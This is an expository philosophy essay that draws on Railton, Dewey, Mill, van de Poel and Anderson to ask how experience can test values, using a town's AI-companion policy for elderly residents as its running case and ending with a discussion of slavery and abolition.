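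Lonnie can catch up with Tad without learning about dehydration. He drinks the milk and feels much worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, another familiar taste, and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within hours, so he buys more, and the next morning he feels much better. On later trips he falls ill again, drinks similar things and recovers. Eventually he wants clear drinks when he is ill and has an aversion to milk. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. He argues that something like it must exist, because creatures would not have survived for long if they had been no more likely to feel well when their essential needs were met.

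The discomfort that corrected Lonnie did not depend on his values. He would have felt worse after drinking milk even if he had wanted it, believed it was good for him and come from a culture that prescribed it. An AI companion that recommended milk could have influenced his choice, but it could not have changed how the milk affected his stomach.

Railton acknowledges that the mechanism often fails. A person can live a normal life without ever recognizing some of their most fundamental interests. Learning becomes less reliable as the link between a choice and its results becomes more indirect. Culture lets people learn from the lives of others, but it can also teach them to want things that are bad for them. The feelings that guide people evolved in conditions often quite different from today's.

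Refined sugar shows how the mechanism can go wrong. Railton points out that people's liking for the taste does not fully explain why consumption exploded once large-scale production became possible. A full explanation also includes sugar's effects on the body and the way production and consumption developed together, increasing both supply and demand. Consumption has kept climbing even where people know that sugar is a health hazard. A companion may be more like sugar than like Lonnie's milk, which made him feel worse almost at once. The companion may be pleasant every evening while the resident's friendships slowly lapse.

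### From one person's good to what is right

So far this concerns only what is good for one person. For Railton, an arrangement is morally right to the degree that fully informed people would rationally approve of it if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He calls this social rationality and argues that facts about it can explain events.

Railton draws a comparison with a rule of building. Someone might say that a roof collapsed under snow because the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes. The "ought" is shorthand for what a roof of that design needs to hold that much snow. Roofs that fall short tend to collapse, so the standard helps to explain the collapse. Railton thinks societies that significantly discount the interests of some group tend to produce discontent and unrest in a similar way.

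The tendency may stay hidden for a long time because the group's members have never had the experiences that would make them want what they lack, or because they are too scattered, weak, or afraid to organize. Unrest becomes more likely when new experiences bring their wants closer to their interests, when repression weakens, or when change stops looking impossible. Even in a society that all its members believe to be just, a group whose interests count for little may become alienated and demoralized, and authority may become less effective. This discontent can help explain why people later change their minds about whether the society is just. It also puts pressure on the society to give the neglected interests more weight, as in the campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

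Railton expects this pressure to work best where almost everyone can harm almost everyone else, which would explain why rules against theft, aggression and broken promises are so well established. He expects it to work worst where power is very unequal, as with slavery and caste. He does not claim that justice wins in the end. New World plantation slavery began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't organize at all. The residents with companions are old and live apart, so the absence of protest in the town is weak evidence that the arrangement suits them.

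Railton's account also includes the test that Cain's lacks. Railton thinks people have grounds to question a moral intuition, however firmly they hold it, if processes that push society toward taking everyone's interests into account play no significant role in the best explanation of it.

### Does the explanation need moral terms?

Critics can accept most of this history and still deny that injustice explains any of it. *Just No Damned Good* raises the general objection that an arrangement is unjust because of its other features, such as who goes hungry, and those features explain the unrest equally well. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, adds that realists who argue that moral facts must exist because they explain things need those facts to be part of the best explanation, not just relevant to an explanation.

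Railton's partial answer is that an explanation can be useful even if a deeper one exists. The valence of an element, which determines how its atoms combine with others, depends on atomic physics, but chemists still learn a great deal by explaining reactions in terms of valence. Whether explanations that cite injustice are useful in the same way depends on whether they reveal a pattern that people would miss if they looked only at the underlying facts.

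*Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* (Sinclair, 2006) argues that wrongness does not explain social instability. Suppose someone claims that an imaginary society, Arcadia, is unstable because its institutions are wrong. If being wrong means that ideally informed and impartial people would disapprove, the claim fails, because such people hardly exist and disapproval that nobody feels can't cause unrest. Wrongness might instead be whatever feature of the institutions would earn that disapproval. Railton suggests this feature is the discounting of some group's interests, but Sinclair finds three things "discounting" could mean, and none of them would both earn the disapproval and explain the instability.

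| Meaning of "discounting" | Is it the same thing as wrongness? | Does it explain unrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving interests unsatisfied | No, because interests conflict, and even the best policy may leave some unsatisfied | Yes |
| Not counting interests equally in decisions | Plausibly | No, because a rich society could consider only its high earners and still satisfy everyone |
| Both together | Plausibly | Only through the unsatisfied interests, since people who go without are just as restless if officials considered them first |

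*Normative Explanations* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, raises a related problem. Since people are selfish, a society that protects each person separately would probably be more stable than one that follows Railton's standard, which adds up everyone's interests and allows large losses to some for the sake of larger gains to others. Railton admits that his evidence is too coarse to distinguish his standard from close rivals. It may not even distinguish it from distant ones. When slaveholders in the American South saw a threat to slavery and rebelled, they too were responding to threatened interests. To conclude that the slaves' discontent revealed an injustice and the slaveholders' did not, one has to weigh the interests on both sides, and the unrest doesn't show how to weigh them.

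Sinclair's argument is convincing about wrongness, but it leaves the evidence in place and clarifies what that evidence supports, which is that people have unsatisfied interests. He also thinks a more modest version of Railton's view can survive, on which moral facts explain some moral judgments but need not explain events such as unrest. The town needs to assume even less. It can treat residents' unsatisfied interests as ordinary facts, learn about them from experience, and state separately the moral premise that makes them matter.

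### Does anyone experience right and wrong directly?

That moral premise would be unnecessary if some experiences presented value directly. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, treats whether any do as a separate question from whether experience can support moral beliefs. Someone might agree with Railton that unrest is evidence of injustice and still think nobody experiences injustice as such. Similarly, a person can regard the complexity of nature as evidence for God without believing that anyone has religious experiences.

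McGrath also distinguishes two senses of "experience". Résumé experience is the kind people list when they apply for a job, such as years of babysitting, and it tends to make them better at something. An impression is a momentary state in which things appear a certain way, such as seeing red, and it can justify a belief directly. A care worker with twenty years of résumé experience may also have an impression that something is wrong as soon as she walks into a resident's room. Her years of work probably improve her judgment, but practice does not always have that effect. A resident gains experience with his companion too. To know whether it has improved his judgment about company, the town would need an independent way to recognize good judgment.

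McGrath's own question is about impressions. James Hutton proposes that moral experiences are emotions. He imagines Fred, who thinks that slavery could be justified if it produced enough happiness. Fred watches *Roots*, a drama about slavery, and changes his mind. Barney, who can't feel emotion, watches it and doesn't change his. Wilma reads the book, feels what Fred felt and changes her mind too, without seeing any of it. Hutton infers that the emotion justifies the new belief and is therefore the moral experience. McGrath replies that the subject of a belief does not reveal what kind of experience justifies it. A reader of *The Scarlet Letter* learns the color of the letter without seeing it, but nobody concludes that experiences of color are not visual.

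McGrath proposes instead that a moral experience is a perception aided by feeling. Suppose someone sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a parking lot. A reaction that something is "off" draws the onlooker's attention to the blow and helps turn what they see into the judgment that the act was cruel. Even fifteen-month-old infants show a basic form of this reaction, and moral education trains it further. To show what someone without it would lack, McGrath uses the example of Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's ethics and wrote to him that she felt "a vast emptiness" and that nothing attracted her. McGrath compares her to a scientist who has learned everything books can teach about color but has never seen any.

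Such experiences can correct values because they concern particular events. McGrath observes that people sometimes realize that a kind of behavior is wrong by witnessing one instance of it. A council member who approved the companions on paper might change her mind when she sees a man sitting in the dark with his dinner untouched.

But if education can train a reaction, a companion could train it too. McGrath accepts that moral experience might systematically mislead people, just as color vision would still be color vision if it showed everyone the wrong colors. If the council member learned her sense of what is "off" partly from her own companion, the scene may not trouble her. She would still see the man and his dinner, so her perception gives her some independent information even when her feeling does not.

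### The special case of pain

McGrath doubts that pain is a distinctively moral experience, since breaking a toe or going to the dentist hurts but has little to do with morality. Pain may still be the best example of an experience that bears on value, because nobody has to learn to mind it. The cat would mind being burned even if a passer-by with a different upbringing might not mind seeing it. Harman's contrast is also weaker for such experiences, because the best explanation of why Lonnie thinks his nausea is awful includes the nausea and how it feels.

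It is easy to draw too much from this. An argument from Lonnie's pain to what other people should do has three steps:

1. Lonnie is in pain.
2. His pain is bad for him.
3. Other people have a reason to prevent it.

Lonnie's experience supports the first step directly. The second step needs the premise that if someone dislikes an experience purely for how it feels, it is to that extent bad for them. A skeptic could object that Lonnie is aware only of a sensation and a strong wish for it to stop, and that calling it bad is already an evaluation. This is correct, but it barely weakens the argument, because people who disagree about almost everything else accept the premise. The premise also fits Railton's definition, since a fully informed Lonnie would hardly want himself to feel sick for its own sake. The words "to that extent" allow for cases like dental treatment, which may be good for a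 patient on the whole although it hurts.

The third step needs a different premise, that what is bad for one person gives others some reason to prevent it. One argument for it is that Lonnie minds his pain because of how it feels, and it would feel the same if it were someone else's. If that feeling gives him a reason to stop his own pain, it seems arbitrary to say that the same feeling in a stranger gives him no reason to stop theirs. An egoist can answer that each person has a reason to end only their own pain. Lonnie's experience would be the same whether or not the egoist is right, so it can't settle the question.

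Railton and Harman both recognize this gap. Railton describes a knave who fully understands that his conduct is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton includes the equal counting of interests in his definition of what is right and does not try to derive it from feedback. Harman allows that seeing the burning cat is evidence of wrongdoing for someone who already accepts that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong.

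Pain also gives incomplete information about what is good for a person. It counts against an arrangement much more strongly than its absence counts in favor. Lonnie felt unwell but could not feel that he was dehydrated, and a resident might lose a good deal from his life without any one moment being painful.

### The input that depends least on the values under test

Of the three answers, inference from ordinary experience depends least on the values that the town wants to test, especially when people suffer, or get what they wanted and are no better off. Intuitions depend on those values most, because AI may have changed a person's sense of what is right. McGrath's moral impressions fall in between, because they combine what a person sees with a trained reaction to it.

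Using ordinary experience as evidence still requires assuming that suffering and unsatisfied interests count against an arrangement, whoever bears them. No observation can establish this, but an assumption makes the argument circular only if it is among the values in dispute, and in the town it mostly is not. Supporters and critics of the companions agree that loneliness is bad for the residents and that the town should care about it. They disagree about whether the companions relieve it. Neither side's position assumes how the residents feel, so their feelings can serve as evidence on that question.

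Other disagreements are harder to settle in this way. Suppose two residents are equally content, one among friends and the other with a companion, and supporters say both lives are equally good. If neither resident suffers or has an unsatisfied want, experience may favor neither side. Or suppose the council comes to believe that old people's loneliness matters less than young people's. The residents' suffering would still be evidence that they are badly off, but no amount of it would refute the council's belief. A critic would have to appeal to something else the council members value, perhaps by asking how they will want the town to treat them when they are old.

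## How does acting on a value test it?

Railton's traveler learned what was good for him by drinking the wrong thing and feeling worse. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people could learn about all their values this way, and could do it on purpose. His view, experimentalism, is that value judgments are hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and examining the results. If he is right, the town can test its belief about the companions instead of waiting to learn something from its residents' moods.

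### What people enjoy and what is worth enjoying

In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey argues against two common accounts of value. The first is that values are eternal standards that people know through reason or revelation. Dewey objects that such standards are too remote to guide anyone, so people who appeal to them end up relying on existing institutions and dogmas. The second is that anything people enjoy is valuable just because they enjoy it. Dewey approves of starting from experience, but he points out that this account leaves no way to criticize an enjoyment, since it makes every liking as good as any other.

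His alternative depends on the difference between calling something enjoyed, desired or satisfying, which reports a fact, and calling it enjoyable, desirable or satisfactory, which judges it. The judgment includes a prediction. Something is satisfactory if it "will do", meaning that it will keep serving its purpose, given what it depends on and what it leads to. Anyone who watches a meal can see that someone has eaten the food, but to know that the food is edible, they have to know what it does to the body.

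Dewey also calls these two attitudes prizing and appraising. To prize something is to like it and tend to pursue it, which even a baby can do. To appraise it is to ask whether one ought to prize it. A resident who gives his companion five stars at the end of an evening is prizing it. His rating is immediate approval, a rating that someone gives during or just after an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences. "This companion is good company for me" is an appraisal, and it could be false even if he gave every evening five stars. Dewey remarks that finding something satisfying may even be a warning to look out for consequences.

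In his view, nothing has value unless someone finds satisfaction in it, but a satisfaction becomes a value only after people have examined its causes and consequences.

### From a failed habit to a revised value

People rarely appraise what they like while everything is going well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anderson uses an example to show what prompts them to do so. Someone who eats ice cream out of habit begins to get stomach aches. At first she knows only that something is wrong. She looks for a pattern and finds that the ice cream is causing the pain, so she now has a definite problem to solve. She could give up ice cream, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines how each would turn out, judges that the lactose-free kind would be best, and tries it.

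Her judgment has the form "if I do this, certain things will follow, and I will value them". It fails if the results she predicted don't occur, or if they occur and she finds that she doesn't value them. If it succeeds, it changes what she wants as well as what she buys. She used to want ice cream without thinking about it, and now she wants a particular kind and knows why.

Anderson's next example shows how a goal can change. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log to cross, but it is narrow at one end and her balance is poor. She also notices a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She no longer wants to go to the lake. She could not have known how much reaching it was worth to her until she knew what getting there would take and what would happen when she arrived. Dewey thinks this is true of goals in general, and that it is irrational to treat a goal as fixed before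 looking into how to reach it and what would follow.

Failure can also change how people understand their problem. When a treatment doesn't work, a doctor may try another or start to doubt the diagnosis. If residents remain lonely after the town makes the companions more talkative, the council could make the companions talk even more, or it could ask whether a lack of conversation was ever the problem.

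Dewey held that a person's goals, duties to others and character are independent sources of moral claims, and that none of them reduces to another. In *The Structure of Dewey's Scientific Ethics*, Pamental (2000) argues that it is a misreading to call Dewey a consequentialist, someone who thinks that consequences alone make an action right or wrong. For Dewey, people learn from the consequences of acting on any of these moral claims. A broken promise to a resident would count against a policy in its own right, and the council would also learn from how the resident felt about it.

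Pamental also warns against expecting universal moral truths from this method. It tests hypotheses about which action is most likely to achieve a given goal in particular circumstances. A hypothesis that succeeds repeatedly becomes a good rule of thumb, but it may stop working when conditions change. For example, "Old people should arrange their own company" might have been a good rule in a town where everyone lived near their relatives, but a bad one after the relatives moved away.

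### Mill's breakdown

A well-known case of a value failing in practice is the breakdown that the philosopher John Stuart Mill suffered at 20. His father, James Mill, had educated him according to the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. According to *'A medicine for my state of mind'* (2015), Bentham held that pleasures do not differ in quality and that it is arbitrary which objects give a person pleasure. An educator could therefore hope to teach a child to take pleasure in whatever benefits everyone, and James Mill tried to do this with praise and blame.

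Mill writes in his *Autobiography* (Landow reprints the chapter on the Victorian Web) that from the age of 15 he wanted to reform the world. He congratulated himself on being certain of a happy life, because his happiness depended on a goal he could always move toward but never fully achieve. This worked well for several years. Then, in a dull mood in the autumn of 1826, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at that instant, and realized that he would not. For months he kept working and giving speeches out of habit, and felt almost nothing.

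John Stuart Mill's gloom began to lift when he read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. He wept at a passage in which Marmontel, as a boy, loses his father and resolves to take his place in the family. Two years later he read Wordsworth's poems, which he called a medicine for his state of mind. He had already tried Byron, who made him feel worse.

Mill did not give up everything he had learned:

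| What he had believed | What happened | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness is the test of conduct and the goal of life | The crisis gave him no reason to doubt it | He kept this belief |
| Someone who stakes his own happiness on improving the world is sure to be happy | He imagined complete success, and the thought gave him no joy | People become happy only by caring about something else for its own sake |
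| Praise and blame can attach a child's pleasure to the general good for life | The pleasure faded, and he blamed his habit of analyzing everything | Education must also cultivate the feelings, for example through poetry |

*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats Mill's early life as an experiment in living, meaning a person's or group's attempt to test a value by living by it. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) quotes Anderson's criterion that a conception of the good must give people an understanding of themselves that they find compelling, and must be able to explain and resolve their crisis. Bentham's theory failed because it gave Mill no remedy for his crisis.

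Mill's own account complicates this reading a little, because he explained his breakdown with the psychology his father had taught him, even though it offered him no way out. According to that psychology, people come to love things by associating them with pleasure. Mill reasoned that analysis dissolves associations with no basis in nature, and that his education had made him analyze too early.

Other explanations also fit. Mill says he was in a dull state of nerves "such as everybody is occasionally liable to", and he may have had an episode of depression that would have come regardless of his beliefs. He was lonely, and thought he would not have been in that condition if he had loved anyone enough to confide in them. He had also won some distinction so young that it no longer excited him. Landow reports the literary scholar E. D. H. Johnson's observation that Mill, a young man with a domineering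 father, began to recover when he read about a father's death, and that he never remarks on the connection. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, gives a reason to be cautious about Mill's account. Mill drafted the *Autobiography* in 1853–54, more than 25 years after the crisis, and later cut emotional passages about his father.

The recovery is weaker evidence than the breakdown. Mill credits poetry and his new outlook, but time had also passed, and he later had several relapses, some lasting many months. Anderson's criterion gives weight to the recovery, which could be a weakness when AI is involved. An AI companion could easily give an unhappy resident a convincing and comforting account of himself, and he would feel that he had understood and resolved his crisis whether or not the account was true.

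Mill's breakdown itself counts strongly against the claim that an education like his makes a happy life certain, because a single failure refutes that claim, whatever caused it. It counts much less against Bentham's view that pleasures differ only in amount, because a lonely or depressed young man might have felt the same under any philosophy.

The case also shows a limit of influence. James Mill controlled his son's education almost completely, and everyone the young Mill looked up to agreed that working for the good of mankind was the surest source of happiness. Mill still agreed with them during his crisis, but he could not make himself feel it. His teachers had shaped his opinions about happiness far more thoroughly than his feelings, so his feelings could count as evidence against those opinions. That evidence took about five years to emerge, and anyone who had assessed the experiment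 after two years would have called it a success.

### Experiments by groups

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued for "experiments of living" by anyone who cared to try them, so that the worth of different ways of life could be "proved practically" (quoted in Lee 2003, *Experiments in Living*). Schliesser describes how the philosopher Ryan Muldoon extends Mill's idea to groups that try out new ways of living together over a long period, and ending slavery was a very large experiment of this kind.

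Schliesser's example is New Lanark, the industrial village Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed his workers better than other employers did, postponed child labor so that children could go to school, and made a lot of money. He called the village an experiment and announced that it had shown that his principles were universal.

Owen had much less evidence than he thought. He published neither his methods nor his data, so nobody could check his comparisons. The profits show that his workers were productive, but not that they lived well. Owen's schools also taught the villagers his principles from an early age, so any later approval of those principles might have been manufactured feedback, meaning feelings, reports or testimony produced by the influence they are supposed to test. A town has a similar problem if it learns from its companions how to think about company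 and then asks its residents whether they are satisfied.

### By what standard did it go well?

Suppose the town cancels its visiting service. A year later, residents rely less on other people and spend their days as they please. A supporter of the change considers this a success because residents are more independent, while a critic considers it a failure because they are more isolated. Both predicted that residents would live this way, so the result can't show which of them is right.

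The bioethicist John Arras makes what Rydenfelt, in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, calls the standard objection to Dewey. Arras read Dewey as treating moral views as predictions of what will happen if people uphold certain values. He objected that people who act on a set of values will tend to get the kind of character or society that goes with them, so getting it doesn't help anyone choose between those values and others. He also thought it unclear what would count as success.

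Some defenses of Dewey still rely on an untested value. One compares ethics to surgery, where a surgeon can judge an operation by how well the patient recovers. Rydenfelt answers that this assumes recovery is good, which the operation's success does nothing to confirm. If each value needs another value to judge its results, the series ends either in a final value that nobody can test or in whatever people happen to want, in which case experience can only teach them how to get it.

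**People revise ends along with means.** Dewey himself replies in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), which Rydenfelt quotes, that nothing could be more contrary to common sense than the idea that people can't change their desires by learning what happens when they act on them. The woman at the ditch began with a goal and lost it as she learned more. An experiment can therefore count against the goal that prompted it.

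But she gave up the lake because she was afraid of being hurt, and she did not test that fear. Dewey admits that in any inquiry, judgment eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear", but he adds that people can appraise that attachment too on another occasion. This removes the most obvious circularity, in which people use a value to judge the results of acting on it. A wider circularity remains, in which they judge each value by the others. That is harmless if the values have different origins, but much less reassuring in the town, where residents may have formed their ideas of independence, company and a good day in conversation with the same companion.

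**A value can fail by the standards of the people who hold it.** Mill believed that happiness was the test and expected his way of life to make him happy. When it did not, he could see by his own standard that something had gone wrong. The same could happen in the town, where supporters say the companions relieve loneliness. If residents who lose their visitors become lonelier, the companions will have failed by the supporters' own measure.

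This further reduces the circularity, because both sides accept the standard before they see the result. It works only when people expect acting on a value to lead to something they could fail to experience. Someone who values obedience for its own sake and expects nothing further from it can't be disappointed. People can also protect a value by claiming less for it. If the supporters respond to a rise in loneliness by saying they only meant to save money, the rise no longer counts against their view, although everyone can see that they now claim less than they did.

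In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, van de Poel and Kudina (2022) emphasize Dewey's view that inquiry starts from an "indeterminate situation", in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They argue that people can recognize such a situation without already having a value that applies to it, much as someone can be bothered by a stomach ache without having a theory of health. They also argue that whether a proposed solution works depends largely on the external world.

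Of the three replies, this one goes furthest towards giving the town outside input, because the values in dispute did not produce the trouble. But people still use their values to decide what the trouble is and when it is over. The unease can also go away while its cause remains. If a resident feels uneasy because his friends have stopped calling, his companion might persuade him not to mind, but his friends would still not be calling. Dewey would not accept that as a solution. He criticizes philosophies that tell people to change their attitudes instead of the conditions they live in, and regards a change of attitude as useful mainly when it helps them to act.

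### Testing a value like a scientific hypothesis

Rydenfelt develops Dewey's reply by comparing it with the way scientists confirm a hypothesis. On one popular account, scientists combine a hypothesis with background assumptions, work out what they should observe if all of it is true, and then look. The hypothesis gains support if they observe it. For a value judgment V, background assumptions B and an experience E:

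V and B together predict E

If E does not occur, then V or B is false, and logic alone does not show which. In the town, V might be the judgment that time with a companion is as good for the residents as human visits. B would include the assumptions that the residents have not fallen ill for an unrelated reason, that they answer questions honestly, and that people whose lives go worse usually come to feel worse. E would be that residents who lose their visitors feel no worse about their lives than residents who keep them.

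Acting on a value tests it only if some experience bears on whether the result is good, as well as on whether it happened. Rydenfelt's main example is the policy of prescribing puberty blockers to young transgender people. Doctors can observe that the drugs stop certain physical changes, but this doesn't show whether they should prescribe them. Rydenfelt proposes that emotions can supply the missing observations. He relies on Peirce, who treated a feeling as a response that may fit its object well or badly and may lead to a judgment. Someone who gets what they wanted and feels regret has some evidence that it was not worth having.

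Such evidence is fallible. According to Rydenfelt, alcohol, medication and closeness to those involved change how people feel, and some feelings merely repeat moral opinions that people already hold. He concludes that people should weigh feelings against everything else they know about the conditions that produced them. Physicists also began with observations that their culture had influenced, and they still reached objective conclusions. He thinks ethics faces mostly practical obstacles, such as the lack of good ways to measure feelings.

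Rydenfelt also distinguishes this method from the search for reflective equilibrium, in which an experience is one more thing to fit with a person's other beliefs. His experimenter makes a prediction about a particular policy and finds out whether it is correct. If it is wrong, they may revise even the general principles they had used as background.

This removes only part of the circle. It supports Sturgeon's point against Harman that physicists need background assumptions too, but one of the assumptions in B, that people whose lives go worse usually feel worse, is partly a claim about what makes a life go badly. That claim is much less disputed than V, so the test can still be informative. Physicists can also check their instruments more easily, by comparing one thermometer with another. Someone who wants to know whether a resident's contentment fits his life has few ways to calibrate it,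 and months of conversation with a companion may belong with medication on Rydenfelt's list of distorting conditions.

The comparison also shows how a supporter could avoid ever conceding. If residents feel worse, the supporter can always blame B, for example by saying that they were ill or had not yet got used to the change. Such excuses might be true, but to prevent them from being used to explain away every bad result, the town has to decide beforehand which ones it will consider and how it will check them.

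### How technology changes values

Dewey's method assumes that people still have values with which to judge the outcome. Van de Poel and Kudina use his ideas to explain how technology changes those values. They think of values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and to some extent share. A new technology can create a situation that the existing tools do not handle well. People then react with discomfort, the discomfort conflicts with the values they have, and they start to inquire. The inquiry can end in one of three kinds of change:

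- **Value dynamism:** people reinterpret an existing value to deal with one situation.
- **Value adaptation:** a reinterpretation spreads to other situations and lastingly changes what the shared value means.
- **Value emergence:** existing values do not help, and people develop a new one.

Their example of value dynamism is Google Glass, glasses with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013. Google understood privacy as wearers' control over their own data. But other people could not tell when a wearer was filming them, whether on a date or in a gym locker room. Some called Glass the end of privacy as they knew it. As they worked out what bothered them, they came to think of privacy as including, for example, the freedom to be ignored by strangers in public. The change was value dynamism if these new meanings stayed specific to Glass, and value adaptation if they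 spread to other technologies.

In this case discomfort exposed something that Google's definition had left out, but the same process could work in the opposite direction. Suppose residents feel uneasy about how few people they see, and the unease fades once they and their companions agree that conversation with an AI counts as company. If that new meaning spread, it would also be value adaptation. The residents might have discovered that they needed less human contact than they had assumed, or they might have lowered their expectations to match what was available. Van de Poel and Kudina's categories fit both explanations, because they describe how values change and not whether the change is for the better. Van de Poel and Kudina also say that people use values to judge whether a situation has been resolved, and that these values may themselves change during the inquiry. If the idea of company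 changes while the town is judging its residents' company, a favorable verdict may reflect the new idea more than the residents' lives.

de Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, built a computer simulation of this account. Its simulated society uses technologies to meet its needs, and the technologies sometimes cause moral problems. Having a relevant value allows the society to notice a problem early. Without one, the society notices only when the problem becomes severe. It can then give the value more weight for a while, give it more weight permanently, or look for a better technology. In 7,168 runs with different settings, de Wildt and van de Poel reproduced four patterns that scholars have described in real societies. Values are stable, societies differ in how open they are to change, moral revolutions sometimes happen, and people sometimes get stuck with a technology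 they find unacceptable. In societies that quickly forgot values they were not using, problems grew worse before anyone noticed them.

The last result suggests that the town risks forgetting why it ever valued visits. But the simulation is not evidence that real values change in this way, and de Wildt and van de Poel leave that question to further research. The simulation also cannot show that people's revised values are better than their old ones. In the model, the programmers' rules give each moral problem a severity between zero and ten, but people in the town disagree about how bad the problem is and whether there is one.

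### The town's trial

The value being tested is that a companion's company is as good for the residents as human visits. The council is considering acting on it by canceling the visiting service for everyone. Instead, it could ask 400 residents who have both companions and weekly visits to join a two-year trial. Half of them, chosen at random, would keep their visits, and the other 200 would go without. All of them would keep their companions.

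Before drawing the lots, supporters and critics would agree on results that would count against the value, and on how to check the most likely excuses:

| Result that would count against the value | Why supporters should accept it | Likely excuse, and how to check it |
|---|---|---|
| After two years, the share of residents who are lonely on most evenings is at least 10 percentage points higher among those without visits | They claim that companions relieve loneliness as well as visitors do | "They need longer to adjust." If so, the gap should have been shrinking during the second year |
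| Among residents without visits, it is more common for a fall, an illness or several missed meals to go unnoticed for over a day | They expect residents to be just as safe | "Those residents were frailer to begin with." Medical records from before the trial would show this |
| The council restores visits for a month at the end, and most of the residents who had gone without ask to keep them | These residents have recently lived both ways | "They are just being polite to the visitors." They can answer in private, to someone else |

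The threshold in the first row is high enough to rule out most chance results. If 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other were lonely, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in twenty trials. The lottery makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. Interviewers with no connection to the companions or the council would ask about loneliness both during the conversation and in the hours after it.

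The companions could still affect the answers. Residents without visitors would probably talk to them more, and might pick up more of the companions' cheerful way of describing an evening. This would make the gap in loneliness look smaller than it is. That way of talking would have much less effect on how long a resident lies on the floor after a fall, so the list should include more than what residents say.

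A trial like this puts people at risk. Rydenfelt suggests that people experiment only where they have a real doubt, and they can often learn enough by imagining the consequences or looking at past experience. The council does have a real doubt, and it was already planning to impose the change on everyone. It should still ask for the residents' consent, let anyone return to visits at any time, and stop early if people are coming to harm. It should record who goes back and why, because counting only those who remain would overstate how content the original group was. It must also keep the visiting service running throughout. Otherwise the visitors may have found other jobs by the time the results arrive, and the town would have no easy way to reverse the change if it proved to be a mistake.

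If none of the results on the list occurs, the value has passed a test it could have failed, and the town has better grounds for it than the agreement between residents and companions. Those grounds would still be limited, since Mill's way of life went well for longer than two years before it failed. The trial also could not settle the harder dispute about two equally contented lives, one among friends and one with a companion.

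A mixed result might be the most useful. Suppose residents without visits are no lonelier than the others, but their falls and illnesses go unnoticed for longer. The council would then have reason to think that the companions provide good company, but that the visitors had also been checking on residents' health without anyone recognizing it as part of their role. It could have a nurse check on residents daily or bring back the visits. To choose, it would have to work out what it had wanted from the visits.

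## What do the people affected by a practice know that others miss?

In the town's trial, supporters and critics of the companions agree beforehand on which results to look for. If none of them lives alone with a companion, they may agree on a poor list. Something similar happened in the American Civil War. When the Union navy captured the islands around Port Royal, South Carolina, in November 1861, the planters fled and left about 10,000 enslaved people behind. Northern abolitionists went there to show that these people would work in freedom. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Port Royal Experiment*, the abolitionists and the federal government planned to judge the experiment by whether free workers could match the cotton harvests of slavery. But many of the workers saw cotton as the master's crop and wanted to grow food.

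Elizabeth Anderson argues that the people affected by a practice know things about it that others rarely notice, and that societies seldom correct serious moral errors until those people make themselves heard. Her main example is the abolition of slavery.

### How power distorts moral judgment

Anderson, following Dewey, holds that people struggle to tell what they want from what is right when they can impose their wishes and answer to nobody. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* explains this view in detail before criticizing it. Powerful people seldom reject a moral principle openly. More often they distort the facts, usually without noticing, until the principle no longer seems to apply.

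The eighteenth-century French philosopher and abolitionist Nicolas de Condorcet believed that slavery violated human rights, but he wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that slave owners, despite their record of rape and murder, could teach the people they enslaved to use freedom responsibly. In the Prindle Institute podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson compares this with his views on women. Condorcet thought women should have equal rights immediately, because withholding them was a violation. He thought a violation could continue for decades only in the case of enslaved people.

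The comparison is useful because the thinker and the principle stay the same while the victims change. Condorcet could have replied that he expected worse consequences in the colonies, but he had imagined them from a distance. Anderson blames Condorcet's privilege and his isolation from the people he was writing about. The town's council members could make the same kind of mistake even if they gained nothing from the companions, because they seldom meet the residents.

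Whole societies can overlook what affected people know, even about their most cherished values. *The Meaning of Freedom in the Age of Emancipation* (Foner, 1994) describes how American colonists in the 1770s called it slavery when Britain taxed them without their consent. About 20 percent of the colonial population was enslaved, yet a writer in South Carolina could call it a land of freedom when most people there were slaves. The colonists could agree about liberty because enslaved people, who were most likely to contradict them, were excluded from the discussion.

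### Why argument did little

In a 2015 address, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, Anderson argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy achieved little against American slavery. Defenders and opponents of slavery both accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of human beings before God, but disagreed about what these required. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves also failed, because they could deny that the two positions were comparable. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favor the abolitionists either, since many white abolitionists shared their opponents' racist assumptions and deference to the Bible.

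Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while few free workers, if any, went south to become slaves. Escape was dangerous and often meant leaving a family behind, so contented people would hardly have tried it. Slaveholders could dismiss a slave's complaint as bad temper, but the one-way movement was harder to explain. Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, tried to explain it in 1851 by describing the urge to run away as a disease, which he called drapetomania.

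Enslaved people also broke tools, walked off plantations without a pass, and fought back against violent masters. According to Tam, this kind of unrest in the French Caribbean and the American South made the masters' abuses harder to overlook, and authorities responded with concessions such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to make formal complaints. Black soldiers who fought for freedom undermined the belief that Black people were unfit for it.

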